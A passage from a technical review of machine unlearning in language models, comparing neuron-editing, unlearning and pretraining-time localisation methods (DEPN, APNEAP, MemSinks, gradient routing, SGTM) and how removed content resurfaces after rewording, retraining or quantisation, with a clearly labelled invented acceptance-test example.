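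Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Mechanistic Unlearning* by locating content differently. They argue that causal tracing, which looks for components that affect the final answer, tends to find the later parts of the model that extract a fact and put it into the required form. If an edit damages only those parts, the fact remains in the model, and a different question may bring it out through other parts.

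Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the layers that first retrieve the fact. They trained probes at every layer to predict the sport of each of 1,567 athletes. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They call the feed-forward layers in this range the fact-lookup layers. For more varied facts, where probes would not work, they first found the components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and then the feed-forward layers that pass information to those components.

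The main experiment trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components. On the original prompt, every choice of components worked about equally well. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often, by over 40 percentage points. Probes showed that after edits guided by causal tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly, while edits to the lookup layers removed much more of that information.

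A second experiment removed the sport of every basketball player. The figures are the share of players for whom the model still gave the right sport:

| Parameters trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
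| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation to causal tracing. Training only the parts that either method located did much worse on multiple choice than training the whole model, which supports the view of Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Training only the lookup layers beat training the whole model by less than 9 points. The experiment is also too easy to pass, because none of the athletes the model had to remember played basketball, so it could succeed by never answering "basketball".

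Relearning is a better test of whether the facts are still there. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the forgotten athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten sports after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. But the appendix describes training the whole model, all feed-forward layers or randomly chosen components as competitive with the lookup layers. On the more varied facts, the models recovered no more than 7 per cent whichever components were chosen, so the results could not be used to rank those choices.

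The experiments therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changes the model's answer, and found that it usually does, regardless of where the edit is made. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer comes back, and found that this is especially likely after editing the parts that extract a fact. Their evidence that editing lookup layers is better than using no localisation is much weaker. Their method also selects whole layers, so it doesn't directly support selecting individual neurons.

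One experiment could settle most of the remaining questions. Researchers would plant facts in known neurons while training the rest of the model normally, as in LACUNA but with masks made of whole neurons. They would then apply the same removal objective to those neurons, to neurons chosen by each localisation method, to random sets of the same size and to the whole model, tuning the training separately for each. If only edits to the neurons holding the facts kept them from returning when the model was asked new questions and retrained, localisation would matter for removal even though it hardly matters for changing an answer. If random sets did just as well after proper tuning, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues would be right, and developers could remove content without first locating it.

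## Testing whether the content is gone and what else changed

A developer who can't tell where a model stores some content can still test what the edited model does. They should choose the prompts and the passing scores before editing, because it is easy to find prompts afterwards that make the edit look good.

| Check, in order | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Measure perplexity on ordinary text | The model no longer leaks because it can no longer write |
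| Repeat the original prompts, sampling many outputs | The content is still likely, though no longer the most likely output |
| Reword the prompts | The edit weakened only one route to the content |
| Make the same edit to matched random neurons | Any damage of this size would have worked as well |
| Measure leakage of data that was not on the list | The edit exposed someone else |
| Examine the intermediate layers and unedited parameters | The model still works out the answer and then suppresses it |
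| Compress the model, and train it briefly on related text | The content comes back |
| Test similar text that should not change | The edit removed too much |
| Repeat all of this after later edits | Edits that are safe alone do damage together |

Perplexity is the first check because a broken model passes every leakage test. The next three checks take little compute, and earlier results show why they are needed. Sampling 21 outputs changed the ranking of OVE-MA and REVS, rewording the prompt undid most of DEPN's effect, and zeroing random neurons achieved about half of DEPN's original effect.

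### When protecting some people exposes others

Wu and colleagues use the term "privacy seesaw" for an edit that protects some private data and makes other private data easier to extract. They found it in the GPT-2 experiment in which DEPN chose neurons using the 22 most exposed phone numbers. They then measured all 27,450 phone numbers in the training emails:

| Phone numbers | Count | Average exposure, before and after | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
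|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the neurons | 22 | 22.36 → 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All memorised numbers, including those 22 | 93 | 16.13 → 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Not memorised | 27,357 | 8.62 → 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

Average exposure fell in every group, so the averages hide 983 numbers that became easier to extract. (The paper's text mentions 3 rises among the memorised numbers, but only the table's 6 adds up to 93.)

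The counts include every rise, however small, and don't show how many of the 977 numbers became exposed enough to count as memorised. The pattern may also have little to do with privacy neurons. A number already near the maximum exposure can hardly rise, while one in the middle of the ranking can move either way, so almost any disturbance to the model could lower the exposure of the most exposed numbers and raise it for a few others. Counting the rises after zeroing random neurons would help test whether the pattern is specific to privacy neurons.

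Wu and colleagues identify two triggers. One is choosing neurons from too few private texts. When they used all 93 memorised numbers, none of those numbers became more exposed, and rises among the rest fell from 977 to 842. The other trigger is editing too few neurons. Using the original 22 numbers, they zeroed different numbers of neurons and checked the 93:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity | Average exposure | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
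|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 8.75 | 15.92 | 25 | 36 | 32 |
| More than 200 | 9.61 | 14.26 | 59 | 20 | 14 |
| More than 400 | 9.87 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| More than 2,500 | 16.74 | 8.18 | 91 | 0 | 2 |

The smallest edit worsened more measurements than it improved, although perplexity improved slightly from its original 8.83. Only the largest edit caused no rises, and it seriously damaged the model.

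### Shifting activations instead of zeroing them

APNEAP (augmented privacy neuron editing via activation patching) is the group's remedy for both triggers. To get more texts for choosing neurons, it uses GPT-4 to write imitations of the known leaks. This sends the real private data to an outside company, which may itself be a breach.

To edit more neurons with less damage, APNEAP shifts their activations instead of zeroing them. It makes a harmless copy of each private text, with zeros in place of the phone number, and runs both versions through the model. For neuron $j$, the paper averages the difference over $n$ pairs and adds a multiple of it to the activation:

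$$V_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_{ij}^{\text{private}} - h_{ij}^{\text{harmless}}\right), \qquad \hat h_j = h_j + \alpha V_j$$

with $\alpha = 10$. As printed, this pushes the neuron the wrong way. Suppose that its average activation is 1.3 on the private texts and 1.0 on the harmless ones, so that $V_j = 0.3$. The formula changes an activation of 1.3 to 4.3, further from the harmless value. With a minus sign it becomes −1.7, which goes far past the harmless value. Subtracting $V_j$ once would have been enough to reach 1.0.

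The shift is the same on every input, so if it is applied after the layer's non-linear function, the edit adds one fixed vector to the layer's output. That vector can affect one person's number differently from another's only through its interaction with later layers. The edit may therefore protect numbers the developer never found, but it could also stop the model from giving a number that it should still be able to give.

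The group compared APNEAP with DEPN and with retraining on data stripped of all private details. The medical reports contained invented personal details. The scores for emails and medical reports are mean reciprocal ranks multiplied by 100.

| Data | Unedited | DEPN | APNEAP | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers, exposure | 16.13 | 11.85 | 9.23 | 3.44 |
| Email addresses | 88.47 | 84.83 | 71.55 | 39.47 |
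| Medical reports | 82.77 | 75.92 | 64.39 | 51.68 |

APNEAP beat DEPN on all three, but Wu and colleagues are wrong to call its protection comparable to retraining. The 5.79-bit difference for phone numbers means an attacker needs about 55 times as many guesses against the retrained model as against the edited one. APNEAP also worked on larger models, lowering exposure from 14.27 to 9.69 bits in GPT-2 XL and from 18.44 to 8.66 bits in GPT-Neo 2.7B, while raising perplexity by less than 3 per cent in both.

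It is unclear how much APNEAP raises perplexity in GPT-2. One table gives a perplexity of 8.92 after APNEAP and another gives 9.92 for an edit with the same exposure, so the rise was either 1 or 12 per cent. Even at the higher figure, APNEAP damages the model much less than zeroing does. Shifting more than 2,500 neurons lowered exposure to 2.71 bits, with a perplexity of 10.20.

None of the 93 memorised numbers showed a rise after APNEAP, compared with 6 after DEPN. Shifting activations contributed slightly more to this reduction than the imitation texts did, leaving 3 rises when used without the texts, while adding the texts to DEPN left 4. These differences are small, and the comparison leaves out the other 27,357 numbers, where nearly all the rises occurred.

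A small student replication on GPT-Neo 1.3B tested whether the computed shifts matter. It compared them with random noise added to the same 759 neurons:

| Edit | Fall in mean reciprocal rank | Fall in exposure | Perplexity (originally 9.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APNEAP's shifts | 43.2% | 30.6% | 10.11 |
| Random noise | 42.9% | 43.6% | 10.37 |

The students concluded that finding the right neurons matters more than choosing the direction of the shift. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they didn't also add noise to randomly chosen neurons for comparison. They tested only GPT-Neo 1.3B on about 200 leaks, and they measured perplexity on the leaking texts themselves, which reveals little about general damage to the model. The result justifies including a noise control in larger studies, but it is too little evidence to dismiss APNEAP's shifts.

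### Answers that remain inside the model

An edited model can compute the deleted answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. Patil and colleagues count an answer as deleted only if it is missing from a short list of candidate answers, because an attacker may be able to check several guesses or use them all. Someone who asked for a phone number to be removed would not be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of 20.

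They edited GPT-J to answer "dummy" to questions about facts it knew, much as PME makes a model answer mail@domain.com. The table shows how often the deleted answer was among 20 candidates taken from the intermediate layers, using the more successful of two methods, or from answers to reworded questions:

| Edit | Intermediate layers | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38% | 29% |
| MEMIT | 73% | 49% |
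| ROME, also trained to hide the answer in intermediate layers | 2% | 28% |
| MEMIT, also trained to hide the answer in intermediate layers | 39% | 51% |

After ROME edits, a single guess from the intermediate layers was right 18 per cent of the time. On a second set of facts, the intermediate layers revealed the answer after 89 per cent of MEMIT edits. PME uses the same kind of update as MEMIT, so a developer should test it the same way.

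Hiding the answer in the intermediate layers did not protect against reworded questions. Training the edit on reworded questions as well helped only when the test used exactly the same wordings. A developer therefore needs to keep some wordings out of training and use them for testing.

These percentages would be easier to interpret with a baseline. The answers were single tokens, such as the name of a country, so a model that never learned the fact might also include the right answer among 20 guesses. For phone numbers, a developer can use invented numbers of the same form as a baseline for the true one.

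Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the parameters directly. They looked for feed-forward output vectors whose 200 highest-scoring tokens clearly described one concept, such as Harry Potter. They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about that concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 105 vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 180 in OLMo-7B.

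They then used several methods to make each model forget the concepts. These are some of the results for Llama-2. Token overlap is the share of all distinct tokens across the old and new top-200 lists that appear on both. The last two columns are BLEU scores comparing the answers before and after, where 1 means no change.

| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
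|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Damaging the concept's vector only | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while still predicting other text well. Like DPO, it changed the answers a lot but barely changed the vectors, which matches what Lee and colleagues found for toxic vectors. Damaging the vector alone was far more selective but changed the answers less, so other parameters must also hold knowledge of the concept.

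Hong and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts bypass unlearning by making these vectors more active. These prompts raised the vectors' activations in the unlearned models, but by about as much as in the original model. The vectors evidently still work, but the rise is not specific to unlearning.

This test has limited use for the methods in this area. Any edit that zeroes or rewrites an output vector automatically passes the test for that vector, so the test is informative only for vectors the edit left unchanged. A phone number is also unlikely to have a vector with a recognisable list of tokens. Hong and colleagues chose concepts that have such vectors, and they acknowledge that the model may store rarer knowledge less visibly.

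Another internal measure is the probability the model gives a forgotten name in the first steps of its answer. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tested nine models trained to forget real people and other entities. Two models never produced the names but still scored above 1, the researchers' threshold for hidden knowledge. Another scored only 0.028 but produced the names on 6.67 per cent of prompts. Developers therefore need to test both the output and the internal activity.

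### Content that returns after more training

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that harmless training can bring removed text back. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then to forget it. Next they trained it on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. The model then produced text much closer to the original than it had after the forgetting step, including some exact passages.

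A simpler experiment shows when this happens. The group trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, and then made it forget the lists until it never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced the pair again:

| New training | Pair seen once | Seen 3 times | Seen 5 times | Seen 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
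| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The new training text never contained "Mark". Relearning "Anthony" restored the link between the two names, but only where the original training had made it strong. A phone number that appears under every email a person sends is therefore more likely to return than one mentioned once.

Hu and colleagues found that training on related text restored the pair most often. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, compared with 20 per cent of the time for women's names and 9 per cent for gibberish. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic matters less than similar sentence structure. For contact details, the most demanding test is probably training the model on other people's details in the same format, which is close to LACUNA's resurfacing test.

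The group studied unlearning by further training rather than by editing neurons, but they cite work by Lo and colleagues in which retraining restored knowledge after neurons were pruned. Setting a neuron's output vector to zero gives no lasting protection, since later training can change those zero weights like any others.

### Content that returns after compression

Companies often compress a model before using it by rounding its weights, which is called quantisation. With $N$ bits per weight, the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

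$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a group of weights. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and that an edit changes another weight from 0.23 to 0.21. With 4 bits, the step is 0.1 and both values become 0.2, so the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, and the values become 0.231 and 0.213.

A change smaller than the rounding step can survive if it crosses a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1, a change from 0.26 to 0.24 becomes a change from 0.3 to 0.2. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.02 crosses a boundary in about one weight in five and disappears in the rest.

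In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also train the model to keep other knowledge. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. The table gives two examples from the Harry Potter books, with the overlap between the model's continuation and the original scored from 0 to 100. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a version of DPO that uses only rejected text.

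| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions on other text held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Two more advanced 4-bit quantisation methods gave similar results on a set of news articles. Plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to preserve other knowledge, scored 0 at every precision, so quantisation did not seem to undo it. But the model also scored 0 on questions it should still have been able to answer.

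Zeroing a neuron avoids the rounding problem because zero rounds to zero. Methods that make small changes to many weights, such as PME, are at greater risk. Anyone who plans to compress an edited model should test the compressed version.

One response is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, trains only the modules with the largest gradients on the text to forget, using a high learning rate. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose whole layers with a method called FOM-UL. It scores each layer by

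$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\ell \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\ell \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A layer with a forget gradient of 4 and a retain gradient of 8 scores about 0.5. One with gradients of 3 and 1 scores about 3, so FOM-UL would train that one first. If the model still reproduces too much, it adds the layer with the next-highest score.

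The group tested FOM-UL on Llama-3.2-1B with invented facts. Memorisation scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, started at 58 before unlearning:

| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 |

FOM-UL's advantage over SURE disappears at 4 bits, where its memorisation score is almost twice as high as at full precision. It still preserves more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, scoring 20.4 against SURE's 18.0. The results support concentrating the changes, but they don't show that choosing layers by this ratio makes forgetting more resistant to quantisation.

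### Damage that average scores miss

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the right token. Severe damage to the model's predictions on a rare kind of text therefore barely affects it. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.001 at one position in every 10,000. The loss there rises by $\ln 900 \approx 6.8$, which adds 0.00068 to the average. A perplexity of 10 becomes 10.007, although the model now almost always fails at those positions.

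In the tests by Mahmood and colleagues, perplexity on unrelated text changed by less than 1.5 per cent in all nine models. The size of the change did not indicate whether the removal had worked. In one model, perplexity changed by only 0.27 per cent, but the model still produced the names it was meant to forget on 13 per cent of prompts.

Standard benchmarks can miss severe damage. After one version of SURE, a model's score on a general knowledge test rose from 28.7 to 29.2, while its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 33.6 to 0.2 and its score on trivia questions fell from 9.1 to 0. The general knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25, and the model's score had little room to fall.

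The most useful test examples are close to the deleted content. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to erase facts, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on randomly chosen facts but by 8.7 points on facts of the same type with the same answer. A more aggressive edit protected better against rewording but lowered accuracy on these neighbouring facts by 27.8 points. OVE similarly damaged other uses of the same word. For phone numbers, the closest examples are other phone numbers that the model should still give correctly.

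An edit may also change a model's answers to prompts unrelated to the deleted content. According to *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a simple classifier can detect from those answers whether the model has undergone unlearning.

### A worked acceptance report

This example and its results are invented. A company has fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its correspondence, and 50 customers ask it to remove their phone numbers. The developer confirms that the model outputs all 50 numbers, then zeroes 300 selected neurons. As a control, the developer zeroes 20 random sets of 300 neurons, matched to the selected ones by layer and how active they are on the 50 prompts. The last column gives the average over these random sets.

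| Check | Pass mark | Unedited | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on other company text | 8.10 or less | 8.00 | 8.04 | 8.03 |
| Numbers output by greedy decoding | 0 | 50 | 0 | 37 |
| Numbers output at least once in 100 samples | 0 | 50 | 2 | 46 |
| The same, with five reworded prompts | 0 | 33 | 12 | 30 |
| Other customers' numbers that the model newly outputs, of 1,000 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
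| Numbers that layer 24 ranks above 99 invented ones | 2 or fewer | 50 | 21 | 48 |
| Numbers output after 4-bit quantisation, 100 samples | 0 | 49 | 2 | 45 |
| Numbers output after brief retraining, 100 samples | 0 | 50 | 15 | 47 |
| Public office numbers still correct, of 200 | 190 or more | 196 | 171 | 192 |
| Perplexity after two more batches of 50 removals | 8.10 or less | – | 8.90 | – |

The edit passes on perplexity and greedy decoding, the two results that a short report would probably give, and fails everything else.

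The choice of neurons mattered. With greedy decoding, the model still produced at least 31 of the numbers after an edit to any of the 20 random sets. Editing the selected neurons removed more numbers than editing any random set, which would happen only about one time in 21 if the selected neurons were no better than random ones.

Sampling shows that two numbers still leak from the original prompts. For any one of the other 48, finding no leak in 100 samples rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a leak probability above about 3 per cent per sample. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 samples. The 12 leaks from reworded prompts are a bigger problem, since an attacker is unlikely to know the original wording. The developer could score the neurons again using all six wordings, but would then need new wordings for the next test.

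The model now leaks three other customers' numbers that it did not leak before. Editing the random sets had the same effect on average, so the cause is probably general disturbance rather than the choice of neurons. This is still a failure, because it exposes the numbers of three people who made no request. The model also lost 25 public office numbers, compared with only 4 for the random sets, so the selected neurons evidently help it produce phone numbers in general.

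Layer 24 ranks the true number above 99 invented ones for 21 of the 50 numbers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, so the model still holds much of the information. After brief training on other people's contact details, the model outputs a total of 15 real numbers. The developer also checks for 50 invented numbers after the same training, and none appears, so the real numbers must come from information that remained in the model.

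The developer applies the later batches in several orders and reports the worst result, because order made a large difference to OVE. Perplexity rises to 8.90, so the company couldn't keep handling requests this way even if the first edit had passed.

The company should not tell the 50 customers that their numbers are gone. It can block the numbers with an output filter while it tries another edit. It also has the model from before fine-tuning, so it can delete the 50 records and fine-tune again, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

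## Training a model so that the neurons to remove are known in advance

The methods described so far start with a trained model, so the developer has to find the neurons or weights that produce the unwanted text. A developer who has not yet trained the model can instead choose the neurons first, train the model to store the risky material in them, and delete them before release. LACUNA confined private data to chosen weights in a similar way, but only to create a test with a known answer.

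### Dropout tied to single examples

The idea comes from image classification. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained networks on pictures after mislabelling 10 per cent of them. A network can reproduce a wrong label reliably only by memorising the picture. In an ordinary network, they zeroed the most important neurons one by one until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

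Ordinary dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each training step. In example-tied dropout, a fixed share of each layer's neurons stays on for every picture. Each picture also has a small set of memorisation neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the developer switches off all the memorisation neurons. The table shows accuracy before and after this step:

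| Data | Mislabelled training pictures | Correctly labelled training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Ordinary mistakes explain most of the remaining accuracy on wrong labels. After the deletion, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17.3 per cent of new pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict any particular wrong label 1.9 per cent of the time. Most of the correctly labelled pictures that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual.

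Language is harder, because a memorised passage consists mostly of ordinary sentences that the model should also learn from.

### Giving each document its own combination of neurons

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) adapts the method to language models. MemSinks divides each feed-forward layer into shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of sink neurons. Each training document has an ID that determines which sink neurons are on while the model trains on it. In the larger experiments, the ID is a hash, a number calculated from the document's tokens, so exact copies always use the same sink neurons.

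The main small-scale model has 344 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer. About 1,229 of the neurons in each layer are in the pool, and about 369 of those are on for any one document. Two documents share about 111 sinks on average, so each document has its own combination of sinks, but no sink is used by only one document.

Repeated text gathers in the sink neurons because each one is off for most other documents, so training on those documents overwrites it less. Grammar and common facts build up in the shared neurons because many documents reinforce them. A document's exact wording is reinforced only when that document repeats, and training on other documents partly overwrites the wording between repeats.

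In a simplified version of the group's analysis, each of $k$ repeats adds $a$ to the score of the right next token, and each of the other $N-k$ training steps takes away $b$. If a share $p$ of the pool is on at any time, the scores that remain are

$$\text{shared neurons: } ka - (N-k)\,b, \qquad \text{sinks: } ka - p\,(N-k)\,b$$

Suppose a story appears once in 40 steps, with $a = 1$, $b = 0.02$ and $p = 0.3$. The shared neurons keep 0.22 and the sinks keep 0.77. When the story appears again, the sinks already predict much of it, which leaves less error for the shared neurons to learn from. In the experiments, $p = 0.3$ worked best, and the separation failed at $p = 0.7$.

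Results from Pythia support this account for text that appears often, but not for rare text. Eichin and colleagues estimated how updates from other training data affect memorised sequences. For sequences that appear more than five times in the training data, those updates worked against the memorised wording from early in training. For memorised sequences that appear five times or fewer, the updates had almost no effect on average. If other text doesn't overwrite a rare sequence, the sequence stays in the shared neurons, so MemSinks might do little to help remove a phone number that appears in two or three documents. The evidence is limited because each group contained only 32 sequences.

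### What deleting the sinks removes

Ghosal and colleagues trained the small model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. After deletion, the MemSinks model's loss on them was about 66 per cent of that of a model that had not memorised them, so deletion undid about two-thirds of the memorisation. The MemSinks model still predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model and better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so it kept the general benefit of the extra text.

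The group also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The remaining gap could still matter. If the loss per token were 2 without memorisation and 1 after deletion, a 20-token passage would still be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as it would be without memorisation. The group measured only loss and left extraction attacks to future work.

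MemSinks gave a better trade-off between forgetting and general damage than searching an ordinary model with either Hard Concrete masks or integrated gradients. Both searches used code from Chang and colleagues. Integrated gradients removed random strings of tokens well but repeated stories poorly, and both searches did more damage when removing a story. Tests that plant random strings may therefore overstate how well a search would work on a page from a novel.

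Ghosal and colleagues argue that ordinary training stores natural text in features that the model also uses for general language. They studied a simplified linear network that could store the text either in these shared features or in a separate direction, and proved that gradient descent does not use the separate direction, because reusing existing features requires smaller weights.

Deleting the sinks removes memorised text in bulk. The developer doesn't need a list of targets, but also can't choose to keep one famous speech, because many documents share each sink. The method also depends on recognising repeated documents. Isolation still worked when 10 per cent of repeats had the wrong ID, but much less well at 50 per cent. A phone number in the signature of hundreds of different emails would be harder to isolate, because each email has a different hash and the number would be reinforced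 across many documents, just like general knowledge.

### Blocking gradients by label

A developer who wants to remove a whole topic can use labels instead of repeats. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a method for this in "Gradient Routing" (2024). The whole model still processes every text, but when training calculates the weight changes, a mask blocks the gradients of labelled text in chosen layers, except those for a designated set of neurons.

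Developers can filter out text they have labelled, but gradient routing is useful when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about trees and forests from a model with 28 million parameters. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although the model became worse at other stories.

They attribute this to absorption. Once the designated neurons have learned from labelled stories, they also respond to unlabelled ones and help predict them, so the other neurons have less to learn. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also became associated with that coordinate.

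Blocking gradients doesn't stop the rest of the model from relying on the designated neurons. Suppose a token in ordinary text needs a score of 2 and a designated neuron supplies 0.5. The other neurons learn to supply 1.5, and deleting the designated neuron leaves the score too low. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. When they tested gradient masking, the model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and got worse at new text after they deleted the memorisation neurons.

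The same problem seems to have affected a 0.7-billion-parameter model that Cloud and colleagues trained. They routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on general web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text, so the final model was selectively worse at biology, but only slightly.

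Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduce co-adaptation by making the model practise without the designated weights. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Processed by | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | Whole model | Designated weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Model with designated weights set to zero | All other weights |
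| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

SGTM also blocks the gradients of the weights themselves. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which changes the training signal for earlier layers and still lets the labelled text alter the layer's output matrix.

To test the effect of label errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights, whereas filtering the training data by label would have let all of it through. Leakage was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny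 by current standards.

### The cost in compute and ability

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The part designated for biology was 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well. A higher number means worse prediction relative to an ordinary model, which is the goal for biology but a drawback for all other text.

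| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also filter out the related fields | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because they used all their compute on the remaining topics. SGTM removed the most biology but lost more ability in related fields than the simple biology filter did, so it is the better choice only if removing the last few per cent of biology matters. It is also less suitable for a developer who wants a second version with biology intact, because even before deletion the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less compute. Looser masking reduced this problem.

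Retraining restored the deleted knowledge slowly. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology as well as an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained on data from the stricter filter. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text, needed only 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the approach to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module for each topic, such as virology or cybersecurity, and a developer can switch off each module separately. A single training run closely matched the results of training five models on differently filtered data. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more ability on the removed topics, while the loss on other topics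 stayed small.

### Less entangled models are easier to edit

This kind of training may also help developers who never delete the designated neurons. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training steps. More SGTM made the models' internal representations of biology articles more distinct from those of other articles, and the largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent.

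The researchers kept the designated weights and applied the same three unlearning methods to every model. They compared the damage to other topics once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, including RMU, the damage to the least entangled models was about a quarter of the damage to the ordinary model. With the third, it was lower by a factor of only 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped.

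This is better evidence than earlier comparisons because it holds the data and the unlearning methods fixed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entanglement. SGTM also gathers biology knowledge into a small part of the model, and this localisation could explain some of the benefit. The models trained with more SGTM may also have known less biology to begin with, as Shilov and colleagues found, which could make the same rise in loss easier to achieve.

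### When a developer can use this approach

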